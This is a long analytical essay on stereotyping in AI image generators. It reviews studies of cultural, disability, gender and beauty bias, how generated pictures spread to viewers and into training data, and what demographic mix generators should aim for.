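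CLIP's score for fit to the prompt rose by 0.7% on average, while the human score fell by about 41%. Seo and colleagues interpret the fall as a loss of cultural detail. But the human score is the average of two ratings, one for cultural representation and one for picture quality, and repeated editing can spoil any picture. In *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), the extended version of the paper, the human score averaged over the five models fell by 54% for the United States, 55% for Nigeria and 17% for Kenya. If the editing had mainly removed details of unfamiliar cultures, the score should have fallen less for the United States. For one model, Stable Diffusion 3.5, the score fell by only about 3%. The experiment therefore shows that CLIP's score misses damage that people see, but not how much of that damage is cultural.

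A smaller test gives clearer evidence of a cultural problem. Researchers asked two editing models to turn a scene from one country into the "style" of another. The models often changed the colours or added a flag but left the clothes and buildings as they were. Pictures for other countries often turned into drawings or paintings, while those for the United States stayed photographic. The word "style" may have encouraged the drawings and paintings, but the instruction for the United States contained it too.

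### What people object to

Ratings measure how often people are dissatisfied, but interviews are better for finding out why. For *AI's Regimes of Representation*, an early study, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) held focus groups with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. The participants suggested prompts, then discussed pictures that four image models made from those prompts.

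The Bangladeshi participants saw Indian culture in pictures that were meant to show their own. Pictures for Bangladeshi Language Day, which commemorates the struggle to have Bengali recognised, had Hindi writing in them. A prompt for "South Asian family" produced pictures of clothes that Pakistanis and Bangladeshis thought looked Indian. The models could imitate Monet and Picasso but not Sadequain, a famous Pakistani painter.

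Others objected that the pictures showed poverty by default. A Pakistani participant had hoped that pictures of people spending their day in Peshawar would show the city's markets, frescoes and old woodwork, but got "a dusty street with a few rickshaws". An Indian participant compared the pictures to tourists' photographs. These participants were objecting to an outsider's view of the region as poor, colourful and slightly out of date. Films and news reports had presented the same view long before image generators existed, and one woman said that people abroad often ask her whether India is full of slums.

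The models in that study are now old, but newer ones draw similar complaints. For *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues worked with 59 people from 19 countries in 2025. After workshops on how to judge AI images, small groups from eight countries rated 312 pictures that Google's Gemini had made of their own countries. Pictures of Uganda showed grass-thatched huts, even when the prompt named the capital, Kampala. Pictures of Mexico showed colourful decorations that people associate with the Day of the Dead, which the Mexican group blamed on the Pixar film *Coco*. Pictures of Irish birthday parties included leprechaun hats and shamrocks.

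Kiden and colleagues use the terms "exoticism" and "cultural misappropriation" from a 2024 community study of India by Sourojit Ghosh and others. Exoticism includes showing people in clothes that belong to their culture but are far more elaborate than what they wear now. Cultural misappropriation here means mixing in features from other cultures, as when pictures of Kazakhstan included Uzbek and Russian elements.

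Kiden's groups found stereotypes in nearly 75% of the pictures, compared with 10% to 16%, depending on the model, in CulturalFrames. The two studies used different generators and different methods. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that showing one picture per prompt makes stereotypes hard to identify. A viewer may think nothing of one picture of an Irishman with a pint of Guinness, but will notice the pattern in a series of them. Kiden's groups also wrote down their expectations beforehand, which may have made them more alert to stereotypes.

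### Missing from the picture, or shown one way

Disabled people, like national groups, complain about how they are shown. In a survey that *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) summarises, people with various disabilities found that pictures often showed disabled people as sad, lonely or in a wheelchair, and that the equipment was sometimes more visible than the person. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) followed up an earlier focus group with a count, and found a wheelchair in nearly 100% of the pictures for "a person with a disability". For chronic illness, the model often drew people in hospital beds with their faces covered. Most disabled people don't use a wheelchair, and many have a disability that no photograph would show. Such disabilities are hard for an image model to depict, since a picture of someone with hearing loss may look like a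 picture of anyone.

Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024), in *I don't see myself represented here at all*, asked 133 people to choose 20 of 50 Stable Diffusion pictures of "a person" and arrange them by how well each matched what they had expected. The picture people most often put in the top two rows ranked 40th of 50 for similarity to the rest of the set. People mostly put the picture that ranked third for similarity near the bottom. So the model's typical person wasn't the one people had in mind. They hardly agreed on an alternative, though, since even the favourite reached the top two rows only 19 times.

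The researchers also interviewed 14 users about pictures of people who shared their gender or nationality. Three of the 14 were nonbinary, from India, Britain and Australia, which is too few to establish what nonbinary people in general think. Ghosh and colleagues report that people from marginalised groups, including nonbinary people and people of colour in the United States, felt most of the harm and were often angry at pictures that were supposed to show people like them. In the South Asian focus groups, the complaint about a painting of "Queer South Asia" was its gaudy colours, which several participants thought models used only for their region.

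There is even less evidence from Indigenous people. In CulturalFrames, some Canadians commented that Indigenous people were missing from the pictures. An Indian participant in the focus groups objected that the pictures made tribal communities look dirty, "even though Adivasi villages and homes are really clean and beautiful". Neither study set out to recruit Indigenous judges.

### Disagreement within a country

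People from the same country often disagree about a picture of it. In CulturalFrames, raters aged 18 to 24 gave pictures an average score of 0.75 for how well they fit the prompt, while raters over 45 gave 0.68. The gap was widest in Chile, where the averages were 0.77 and 0.45. Chile had only 35 raters, with an average age of 31, so the over-45 group may have been only a few people. Women gave higher scores than men in Chile (0.80 and 0.68), while men gave higher scores than women in China (0.70 and 0.60).

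Some disagreements between judges from the same culture are just differences in strictness. Two Chinese judges objected that a picture of a Laba Festival feast showed the wrong porridge, but one gave it 0 and the other 0.5. Other disagreements depend on what a judge has had reason to learn. When Gemini put a Swiss person in Bavarian lederhosen, the one German-speaking Swiss judge marked the picture as incoherent, while the French speakers saw nothing wrong. In the South Korean group, only the youngest judge objected to faces with double eyelids, a feature she linked to the country's harsh beauty standards.

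Where people live also affects how they judge pictures of their culture. Irish people abroad minded the Guinness in the pictures more than those in Ireland did, because it reminded them of remarks they had put up with. The Irish group also laughed at these pictures and rated them fairly positively for emotion, so the ratings alone would not have shown their annoyance.

The clearest example involves caste. Qadri and colleagues showed Indian participants pictures of the daily life of Dalits, who are at the bottom of the Hindu caste hierarchy. A Dalit academic described in detail how the pictures reduced that life to dirt and hardship, with none of its songs, dances or celebrations. Even a Dalit family's Diwali looked like an upper-caste one. Participants from other castes didn't identify these problems in as much depth.

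Class is harder to study this way, because the participants had to speak English and many were academics. The researchers concede that the groups probably leaned towards the urban upper class. One Pakistani participant regretted that the pictures showed old open markets and no upscale ones, but people who shop at open markets might not have missed the upscale ones.

### What a majority vote leaves out

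One way to correct a foreign default is to let a country's own people vote on the pictures. This would probably catch the Hindi writing in pictures of Bangladeshi Language Day, but it could also give one group inside the country the power outsiders had before.

Suppose that a sixth of the raters are Dalits, roughly their share of India's population, and that only they object to a picture. With three raters, the picture fails the vote only if at least two of them are Dalits. If $p$ is the share who object, the chance of this is

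$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

which is about 7% for $p = 1/6$. Adding raters makes it worse. With nine raters, the chance that at least five object is below 1%. A larger panel represents the majority's view more reliably, and the majority hasn't noticed the problem.

An average score can also hide strong objections from a minority of raters. If a sixth of the raters give a picture 0 and the rest give it 1, it scores 0.83. It gets the same score if a third of them have a minor complaint and give it 0.5, and the rest give it 1. Comparing scores by group would distinguish the two cases, provided the panel includes enough people from each group.

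The way CulturalFrames chose its prompts could exclude minority traditions. A prompt stayed in the benchmark only if at least two of three local people agreed that it described something observable in their culture and in line with its values. A celebration known only to a minority could therefore be dropped before any images of it were generated. Except for China, raters also had to live in the country whose culture they judged, which excluded emigrants. To their credit, the researchers kept the raters' written reasons for their scores, so readers can still see an objection that only one rater raised.

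Dividing raters into smaller groups has limits too. Qadri and colleagues point out that a panel of Dalits would have its own inequalities, and that no definition of a community includes everyone. They recommend considering who is missing from a panel instead of looking for a perfectly representative one.

### Happy with the stereotype, or happier without a picture

Not everyone wants the stereotypes removed. The Swiss judges found stereotypes in every picture of Switzerland but called none of them demeaning. They explained that the pictures showed an idealised Switzerland that the country itself promotes, partly to attract tourists. The Ugandans called 60% of theirs demeaning and worried that the huts in the pictures would keep tourists away. Switzerland has the money and influence to publish its own image, and the Swiss participants felt they had some control over how others see them.

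People may still object to how their culture is pictured even when a group from their country calls few pictures demeaning. The Nigerian group called only 3% of its pictures demeaning. The group's two men had no objection to one picture of a Nigerian person, but the only woman, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, found it demeaning and unsatisfactory.

People also disagree about whether a generator should draw their community at all. A Rohingya man from Myanmar told the workshop that he had tried almost every AI platform and never got a picture of Rohingya people that looked right. He wanted the generators to learn. Another participant suggested that a generator should instead refuse to draw a community it knows too little about, or one that doesn't allow it.

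In the South Asian groups, an Indian participant worried that if a generator could copy kalamkari, a traditional style of textile printing, it would be easier to override the people who practise it. A Pakistani participant doubted that AI pictures could ever be fair, because so much of the existing material shows the region from an outsider's point of view, and wondered whether "it's better to just opt out".

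## How the images reach viewers and what they change

People who choose not to use image generators still can't easily avoid seeing AI-generated pictures. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, cite an estimate that 15 billion AI-generated images circulate online. OpenAI's users alone now make 4 billion a week, enough to match that total in less than four weeks. Most of these pictures presumably never leave the chat where someone made them. Viewers will often see a generator's default depictions only if people choose them for advertisements, lessons and social media feeds.

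### From one prompt to many viewers

Meta told investors in January 2025 that more than 4 million advertisers were using at least one of its generative AI tools. That figure includes advertisers who use only the text tools, so the number who generate images may be much smaller.

Stock libraries sell the same picture to many customers. Getty Images stopped accepting AI-generated pictures from contributors in 2022, while Adobe Stock sells them with a label. A designer who licenses one for a bank's leaflet doesn't see the prompt that produced it, and the leaflet reaches the bank's customers without the label. News sites buy from the same libraries. In November 2023, the Australian outlet Crikey reported that some small websites had illustrated the war in Gaza with a picture from Adobe Stock without telling readers that it was AI-generated.

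On social media, the person who makes a picture often publishes it too. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study of 14 creators and 15 viewers. All the creators had used AI to make or edit what they post, and seven had used it for still images. Of the viewers, 14 had come across content they suspected was AI-generated. The groups are too small to estimate rates for the public.

Pictures also move between these places. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) traced where Google's image results for jobs and social roles came from. Personal blogs were the most common source, followed by business, news and stock-photo sites. A generated picture on a blog can therefore appear in an image search, and someone else can then use it in a presentation.

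A schoolbook has editors who might catch a bad picture, but a picture they miss can stay in classrooms for years. Homemade stories skip the editors. Google's Gemini Storybook lets parents and teachers make illustrated stories for a particular child. (The University of Washington study that UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) describes found few female animals in AI-written stories, but it measured text and not pictures.)

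At each of these points, somebody could reject a stereotyped picture and ask for another. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* tested how people choose, in five preregistered experiments (the researchers published their plan before collecting data) with 2,994 American adults. People made less biased choices when the options were less stereotyped. Making people aware of stereotypes wasn't enough to stop them choosing stereotyped pictures that looked harmless. Because generators draw many subjects in only a few ways, thousands of users who each choose a picture may still publish much the same scene.

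### Pictures of poverty

Researchers have run into a problem similar to that of the fundraiser who asks for a village school in Malawi and gets torn shirts. In *Reflections before the storm* (2023), the global-health researchers Arsenii Alenichev, Patricia Kingori and Koen Peeters Grietens tried to get Midjourney to reverse a familiar charity picture, in which a white doctor treats suffering Black children. Midjourney could draw Black African doctors and suffering white children separately, but when the researchers asked for both in one scene, the children were Black in nearly all of more than 300 pictures.

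This is worse than a default, because the prompt specified the children's race. Newer generators follow prompts more closely, so this failure may now be rarer. It still suggests that the model strongly connected Black children with receiving aid, and when a prompt doesn't mention race, that connection determines who appears in the picture.

By October 2025, Alenichev had collected more than 100 AI-generated pictures of extreme poverty that charities and individuals had posted in campaigns, according to the Guardian's *AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images being used by aid agencies*. Stock sites were selling similar pictures, with captions such as "Photorealistic kid in refugee camp". Somebody asked for these pictures of poverty, so the generator isn't solely to blame. Contributors to stock sites generate what charities seem likely to buy, and charities choose from the results, all of which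 can happen without either having seen a refugee camp.

Protecting real children is a serious reason for charities to use such pictures. Plan International, a children's charity, used them in a 2023 campaign against child marriage and told the Guardian that it had wanted to protect the privacy and dignity of real girls. A photograph of a hungry or abused child can still be circulating when she is an adult, and a young child can't meaningfully consent to being photographed. Generated pictures are also cheaper than sending a photographer.

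But a generated picture protects only the person who would otherwise have been photographed. It doesn't protect the families in Malawi, who also lose the chance that a photographer will visit the school and bring back a better picture. Generating a picture can't show the charity that its idea of the school is wrong. Plan International has since advised its staff against using AI to depict individual children.

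Charities may also lose money if donors learn that a picture is AI-generated. Luis Arango and colleagues found in *Consumer Responses to AI-Generated Charitable Giving Ads* (2023) that people who knew this were less willing to donate, so a charity has a financial reason not to label its AI-generated pictures.

### Who looks like a financial manager?

Glickman and Sharot tested whether skewed pictures change what viewers believe. They asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. Men of all races make up only 44.3% of financial managers in the United States.

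In each of 100 rounds, the experiment's 100 participants saw photographs of six real people (a white, an Asian and a Black man, and a woman of each race) and clicked on the one they thought most likely to be a financial manager. One group then looked at the AI-generated managers, three at a time for a second and a half, and repeated the task. A control group looked at fractals instead.

The first group chose white men 32.4% of the time before seeing the AI pictures and 38.2% afterwards. The share for Asian women fell from 20.2% to 17.1%, which accounts for about half of that increase. In the control group, the share for white men fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The two groups' changes therefore differed by about 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 13). The standardised effect was d = 0.46, nearly half the typical spread between participants. A follow-up experiment replicated the result.

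The experiment compared the AI pictures with fractals, so it shows that the pictures changed people's answers, but not that it mattered that they were AI-generated. Real photographs with the same proportion of white men might have had the same effect.

Experiments on image search suggest that AI-generated images would influence viewers' ideas about who does a job. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, showed 130 Americans search results for four trades that few people know, such as peruker (a wigmaker). For some trades, 90% of the people in the results were men, and for others, half were. When asked whether a man or a woman was more likely to do the job, participants said a woman 31% of the time after the mostly male results and 58% after the balanced ones. When choosing between a man and a woman to hire, they chose the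 woman about 24 percentage points more often after the balanced results. In two further experiments, with 137 and 128 people, results that were 70% women made participants favour women.

These effects are much larger than the effect for financial managers. The tasks differ, but prior knowledge is a likely reason, since few people have an opinion about who makes wigs. For more familiar occupations, *Representativeness and face-ism* cites a 2015 study in which search results shifted people's estimates of the gender balance by about 7%.

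To compare pictures with text, Guilbeault and colleagues had 423 Americans look up 22 occupations each, some using Google Images and others Google News, while a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated each occupation from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The picture group's ratings were on average 0.06 further from the midpoint than those of either other group, while reading text made no measurable difference. That average is small, but the difference was much larger for some occupations. "Model" was rated −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the picture group.

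This is partly because text can leave a doctor's gender unstated, which a photograph rarely does. But even when the text did state a gender, people who had uploaded gendered pictures reported stronger gender associations than people who had uploaded gendered descriptions of the same jobs.

### Does it help to know that a picture is AI-generated?

Labels could in theory protect viewers by warning them that an AI-generated picture is weak evidence about the real world. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) reports four preregistered experiments that tested this with American participants. Each person saw six AI-generated pictures and then estimated a percentage, such as the percentage of American journalists who are white or of Middle Eastern men who have beards. Some saw Stable Diffusion's usual pictures, in which every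 journalist was white or every man had a beard, while others saw a more varied set. The researchers told some participants that an AI had made the pictures and others that an artist had.

People who saw the varied sets gave lower estimates on all four questions than people who saw no pictures. The uniform sets raised estimates on three questions and had no clear effect on the fourth, about white professionals. The label made no significant difference to any of the results. Glickman and Sharot's participants also knew the pictures were made by AI, and their answers still changed.

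The lower estimates, which AlDahoul and colleagues describe as less biased, aren't necessarily more accurate. In the varied set, one journalist in six was white, far below the real share in the United States. Someone who used those pictures as a guide would underestimate the share instead of overestimating it.

### Real people beside generated faces

In those experiments, viewers' beliefs moved towards what the pictures showed. Their judgments of real people's looks can move in the opposite direction, because an ordinary face may seem less attractive after a series of beautiful ones.

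Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, first measured how beautiful generated people are. They gave 27 image generators prompts that named details such as a job or nationality but never mentioned looks, and 550 American adults rated some of the faces from 1 to 7. Photographs of real people averaged 3.10. Each of the 23 generators with enough ratings to compare produced faces that averaged 0.34 to 2.06 points higher.

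The generated images flattered some groups more than others. With every generator, faces from prompts for white people scored higher than those from prompts for Nigerians on the study's two main automated measures. Such scorers can be biased, so the researchers also ran them on real photographs. With one scorer, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.61 standard deviations for generated faces but 0.23 for real ones, so the scorer's bias doesn't explain the whole gap.

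The researchers then had 570 American adults assess applicants for a customer-service job. Each person rated eight profiles with either ordinary photographs, retouched versions of the same photographs or AI-generated faces. They also rated twelve test candidates, mixed in with the others, who had real photographs and were the same for everyone. Participants who saw the ordinary photographs would have interviewed 77.4% of the test candidates, compared with 72.5% for those who saw the AI faces. Roughly one test candidate in twenty therefore lost an interview because they appeared alongside AI faces. The AI group also found the test candidates slightly less trustworthy. Retouched photographs had no such effect, and participants who saw them would have interviewed 78.2% of the test candidates.

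The researchers deliberately chose very attractive AI faces, which had an average rating of 5.75, against 2.99 for the ordinary photographs. The mild retouching barely changed the faces' scores, so the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of beauty. Photographs of fashion models might lower the ratings as much. Experiments with attractive real people found a similar contrast effect as early as 1980. The main change is that image generators let anyone fill a website with such faces at almost no cost.

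### From an afternoon's experiment to lasting change

These experiments mostly measured beliefs about who does which job, along with a few hiring decisions. None tested whether pictures of teachers listening to pupils make viewers value equality more, or whether many pictures of cheerful dinners make restraint seem old-fashioned. Beliefs about what is normal could plausibly shape values. A child who sees only families that make rules together may come to think of this as normal, and later as right, but the experiments cover at most the first of these changes.

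The experiments were also short, and in most of them people answered within minutes of seeing the pictures. The longest delay was three days, in Guilbeault and colleagues' study, which used ordinary search results. Their follow-up was an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair men with science and women with the liberal arts. Only the people who had searched for pictures still showed a stronger association than the control group. The researchers treat this result as suggestive because psychologists dispute how reliable the test is. None of the experiments with AI pictures described here followed viewers for weeks or years, and Glickman and Sharot say it is still unknown how long their effect lasts.

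AlDahoul and colleagues asked participants to write down the apparent race of everyone in the pictures, then asked what percentage of the profession was white. Some participants could easily have taken this as a hint about what the researchers were looking for and answered accordingly, without believing their answers. This is less of a concern in the hiring experiment, because nobody had to say anything about looks and participants trying to be helpful had no obvious reason to rate the later candidates lower.

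Outside the laboratory, generated pictures are also only part of what people see. Suppose someone sees 100 pictures of financial managers in a year, and white men make up 50% of the people in the ordinary pictures and 85% of those in the generated ones. If 10 of the pictures are generated, the overall share of white men rises from 50% to 53.5%. If 50 are generated, it rises to 67.5%. A viewer who works with financial managers has better evidence than either set of pictures. Generated pictures should therefore matter most for people and places that the viewer rarely sees in any other way, such as a village school in Malawi.

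Repetition could strengthen the effect, though. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 50 people judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, and after each answer they saw the judgment of an AI system that was biased towards "sad". The share of "sad" answers they gave before seeing the AI's judgment rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last, when the correct share was 50%. But advertisements don't give viewers this kind of feedback after each judgment they make.

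### Viewers who read a picture differently

When viewers' attitudes shift by a few points on average, some viewers may have accepted the picture, some rejected it and some ignored it. The cultural theorist Stuart Hall gave the standard account of such differences in a 1973 paper, *Encoding and Decoding in the Television Discourse*. Producers encode a meaning when they choose words and pictures. Viewers decode it using what they already know and believe, and may arrive at a different meaning from the one the producers intended.

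Hall distinguished three ways of decoding. Suppose a charity's poster shows barefoot children beside a cracked wall. A viewer with a dominant reading accepts the poster's message that African schools are poor and need help from abroad. A viewer with a negotiated reading accepts it in general but makes exceptions, perhaps because a colleague from Malawi went to a good school. A viewer with an oppositional reading understands the message but rejects it, and sees the charity as using poor children to raise money.

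David Morley tested the theory by showing episodes of a British current-affairs programme to 29 groups, and published the results in *The 'Nationwide' Audience* (1980). Social class alone didn't predict how people interpreted the programme. Apprentices mostly accepted its outlook, while trade-union shop stewards attacked it. Some Black students did neither, because they found the programme irrelevant to their lives.

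The theory needs some adjustment for image generators, because perhaps nobody meant anything by the cracked wall. Viewers will still tend to look for an intention. Donors who mistake the poster for a photograph will assume the charity chose to show them the wall.

People can reject a picture's message only if they notice it, and those who already share a bias may be least likely to notice. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites evidence that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to recognise that image results are skewed. Viewers may also miss a stereotype about a place they don't know. The Irish participants laughed at the Guinness in Gemini's pictures, but a viewer in Brazil might conclude that Irish people drink a lot of it.

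Viewers don't always know that a picture is AI-generated. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) reports that people in earlier studies did only slightly better than chance. In *Unspectacular Feed*, the 15 viewers recognised AI pictures in 27 of 45 attempts. Every picture in that test was AI-generated, so always answering "AI" would have earned full marks. Alvero and colleagues' raters, however, could generally tell generated faces from real ones. But recognising a picture as AI-generated may not be enough to make people resist its influence, since labels didn't weaken the effects AlDahoul and colleagues measured.

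### When generated pictures become training data

Software that collects training data can pick up generated pictures from public web pages. Some developers also add synthetic pictures on purpose, as Microsoft's Lens team did. The defaults of current generators can therefore become part of the training data for later ones.

Whether this makes a skew worse depends on how many generated pictures get in and on whether the generator exaggerates its data. Let $s_n$ be the share of classroom pictures in the $n$th training set that show a teacher lecturing, and let $m$ be the share of pictures that come from the previous generator. Then

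$$s_{n+1} = (1-m)\,s_0 + m\,g(s_n)$$

where $s_0$ is the share in real photographs and $g(s_n)$ is the share that the generator draws after training on the $n$th set.

If the generator reproduces its data exactly, then $g(s) = s$, and the share never moves from $s_0$ (apart from chance), however many generated pictures get in. But suppose that the generator squares the odds, as guidance did in the earlier example where 3 to 1 became 9 to 1. If 70% of real photographs show lecturing, the shares eventually settle at these values:

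| Generated pictures in the training set | Lecturing in the training set | Lecturing in new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 84% |
| 30% | 76% | 91% |
| 70% | 90% | 99% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

A steady supply of real photographs stops the skew from growing without limit but doesn't return it to its original level. Filtering could also shrink that supply. Some reward models score polished AI pictures much higher than real paintings, so a developer who filters with a similar scorer may keep a larger share of the generated pictures than of the real ones.

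Rohan Taori and Tatsunori Hashimoto studied such loops in *Data Feedback Loops* (2023) and found that bias stays fairly stable when a model's outputs resemble samples from its training data. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023), Sina Alemohammad and colleagues trained image models on pictures made by earlier models. Without enough new real pictures in each round, either the quality or the variety of the results got worse.

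The evidence on social bias is more mixed. For *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024), Tianwei Chen, Yusuke Hirota and colleagues replaced a growing share of the photographs in two datasets with Stable Diffusion images, then trained new models on them. Bias didn't consistently increase, and on some measures it fell. However, these models match or describe pictures rather than generate them.

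One model can also push different skews in opposite directions. When AlDahoul and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion XL for "a photo of a person", 65% of the people were men and 47% were white. In a sample of faces from LAION-5B, about half were men and 63% were white. A model trained on Stable Diffusion XL's pictures might therefore draw more men than one trained on the original photographs, but fewer white people. (The sample wasn't matched to the prompt, and as Seshadri and colleagues showed, captions can account for much of a gap like this.)

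Comparing successive releases of commercial generators can't show how much the loop contributed to any change, because companies change a model's data, tuning and design all at once. The results are also mixed. The attractiveness gap between generated and real faces shrank from Midjourney's version 6 to version 8 by automated scores, but grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points by human ratings. Between OpenAI's last two models, the human-rated gap fell slightly, from 2.06 to 1.81. *Recapitulation of Ageism in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images* compared pictures of older people from 2022 and 2023 and found no significant change in the mix of men and women.

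People are also part of the loop, because their photographs, captions and votes become training data. Users may come to prefer the kind of images a generator produces, as Guo and colleagues suggest, and then vote for more of them. Glickman and Sharot's experiment with happy and sad faces shows on a small scale how this could happen. The original human judges classified 53% of the groups of faces as "more sad", when the correct figure was 50%. An AI system trained on their answers classified 65% that way, and the judgments of the next set of people moved towards the system's.

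The system exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a 3% lean towards "sad", it reproduced the 3% lean. When they trained it on random answers with the same lean, it classified every group as sad, because the lean was the only pattern it could learn. In a parallel version with people in place of the AI system, the bias didn't grow.

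## Whose values a generator should follow

A developer who wants to stop a skew from growing has to decide what mix is right. The prompt "a doctor", for example, leaves the doctor's sex open. Across a large set of pictures, the developer could aim for at least five mixes of men and women: the mix among the world's doctors, the mix among doctors in the user's country, equal shares, the mix in the training data, or the mix in the society one hopes for.

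Women made up 43.9% of the world's doctors in 2023, according to *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex* (2026), though the estimate is rough (95% uncertainty interval 34.5% to 53.2%). The share was 50.04% in the UK in February 2025 (General Medical Council, *More female than male doctors for first time ever in the UK*) and 24.4% in Japan at the end of 2024 (Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare). Of the pictures of doctors that Seshadri and colleagues checked in Stable Diffusion's training data, 40.8% showed women.

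| Target | Women among doctors shown to UK users | Women among doctors shown to Japanese users |
|---|---|---|
| The world's doctors | 44% | 44% |
| The country's own doctors | 50% | 24% |
| Equal shares | 50% | 50% |
| Stable Diffusion's training pictures | 41% | 41% |
| The society one hopes for | no official figure | no official figure |

A user in the UK would see nearly the same mix of men and women under any of the first four targets. A user in Japan would see twice as many women under a target of equal shares as under one that matched national figures.

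Some skews look wrong whichever target one picks. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), 98 of the 100 surgeons that Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew were men. Women make up 16.9% of UK doctors in surgery and about 9% of Japan's general surgeons, so matching even the Japanese figure would require several times as many women as the model drew.

### The case for each target

When a prompt for a doctor names no country, the worldwide mix of men and women among doctors is a natural choice because it counts every doctor once, though it doesn't describe any actual place. According to the OECD, women are over 70% of doctors in the Baltic countries and around 25% in Japan and Korea. Images that matched the world average would show too few women for Riga and too many for Tokyo.

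National figures avoid this, and they suit a poster for a local waiting room. Their worst flaw is that they make the results of past unfairness a standard. In 2018, Tokyo Medical University admitted that it had been lowering women's entrance exam scores, so a generator that matched Japan's figures would partly reproduce the effects of that discrimination. It also isn't obvious which national figure to use. One option is the share of women among doctors aged 29 or under in Japan's hospitals and clinics, which is 36.8%.

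Giving each group an equal share of images requires no statistics and treats neither sex as the normal one. Guo and colleagues note that research on fair image generation typically assumes this target. But someone has to decide which groups to count. A split between men and women leaves out nonbinary people, and for ethnicity the shares depend on who writes the list. OpenAI's old list of descents included white people twice and omitted East Asians. Even someone writing a careful list has to choose whether to count Asia as one group or several, and each extra Asian group lowers every other group's share.

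Developers choose the collections a generator trains on, and filters and missing alt text then change the mix, so a developer who matches the training data can't accurately say that the pictures reflect what people publish, with nothing added. Models also don't reliably reproduce the proportions in their training data. Women made up 8.8% of the doctors Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew with one prompt wording and 53.4% with another. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney drew a man 82.1% of the time when prompts named an occupation, but 65.7% when they described the role instead.

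The argument for showing a better society relies on evidence that pictures change expectations. People were more willing to hire a woman for an unfamiliar trade after seeing gender-balanced search results, so a picture book with many women surgeons might benefit a girl in Osaka. But people disagree about what a better society is. Afghanistan's rulers, for example, barred women from medical training in 2024 and presumably consider that an improvement. Hopeful pictures can also hide a problem, since a reader who only sees men and women operating together may wonder why anyone still complains about inequality in surgery.

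All five targets describe large sets of pictures, but a user usually sees only a few. A generator that matched Japan's figures exactly would still, by chance, return four men in a grid of four about a third of the time (0.756⁴ ≈ 0.33).

### What is true, what is fair and who decides

People who argue about these targets often confuse three questions. The first is what share of Japan's doctors are women, a question of fact that the ministry can answer. The second is whether it's fair to show women in only a quarter of the pictures. That is a moral question, and the ministry's figure is relevant but doesn't settle it. The third is who has the authority to decide for Japanese users, which someone can lack even if they are right about what is fair. The decision could belong to OpenAI, the Japanese government, the doctors or the person typing.

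The Gemini case shows how easy it is to confuse questions of accuracy, fairness and Google's right to choose what its generator draws. Gemini's images of the Founding Fathers were historically inaccurate, but that doesn't show that varying the people drawn for "a doctor" is unfair, or that Google has no right to do it.

Accurate pictures can also be unfair. Some village schools in Malawi do have cracked walls, and a picture of one could be accurate. But if every picture of a Malawian school shows cracked walls, the selection is unfair because it leaves out the schools without them.

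### When a portrayal does harm

The researcher Kate Crawford helped popularise the term "representational harm" in 2017. Philosophers had already been arguing about the underlying wrong for decades, in debates about recognition.

In *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), Charles Taylor argued that people form their sense of who they are partly from how others see them, so a society that keeps showing a group a demeaning picture of itself can harm that group's members. Nancy Fraser objected that this makes the injustice depend on psychological harm. She argued that misrecognition is unjust because it stops people from taking part in social life as equals, whether or not it hurts their self-esteem.

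The two accounts differ over the charity advertisement with the torn shirts, which the pupils' families may never see. On Taylor's account, it harms them only if the donors' view of Malawi eventually reaches them. On Fraser's, it harms them if donors, employers or visa officers come to treat Malawians as people who receive help and have nothing to offer. One could also hold that the advertisement wrongs the families simply by what it expresses, like an insult that its target never hears.

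What counts as evidence depends on which account is right. Interviews with the people depicted mostly test for the harm Taylor describes, and hiring experiments mostly test for the harm Fraser describes. Fraser's account also explains why the Swiss judges could tolerate chalets in every picture, since the chalets don't lower anyone's opinion of Swiss job applicants.

Neither account is mainly about how often each group appears. A generator could make half of its doctors women and still show all of those women as 25 and beautiful. Taylor and colleagues, who audited the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, warn that including more of a marginalised group's pictures in training data could make the harm worse.

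### Should pictures match their audience?

A developer can consult counts of real doctors when deciding how to depict them, but no statistic establishes how often a pictured teacher should lean in and listen. Even a perfect survey of classrooms would only describe what teachers do, and no one has agreed on how to convert survey scores for whole countries into pictures.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns against aligning models to a "Silicon Valley default". A popular response to the same worry about pictures is that a generator should match its audience. Written out, the argument is:

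1. Pictures express values.
2. Outsiders shouldn't impose their values on people who don't share them.
3. A default chosen by a foreign company imposes the company's values.
4. So the audience's own values should govern the defaults.

Pictures express values, at least when many of them show the same leaning. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) offers a serious defence of the rule against imposing values. He starts from the philosopher John Rawls's observation that reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live. Even someone who had found the true morality couldn't expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and argument alone, so building it into a powerful technology would mean forcing it on them. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people could accept as fair while still disagreeing.

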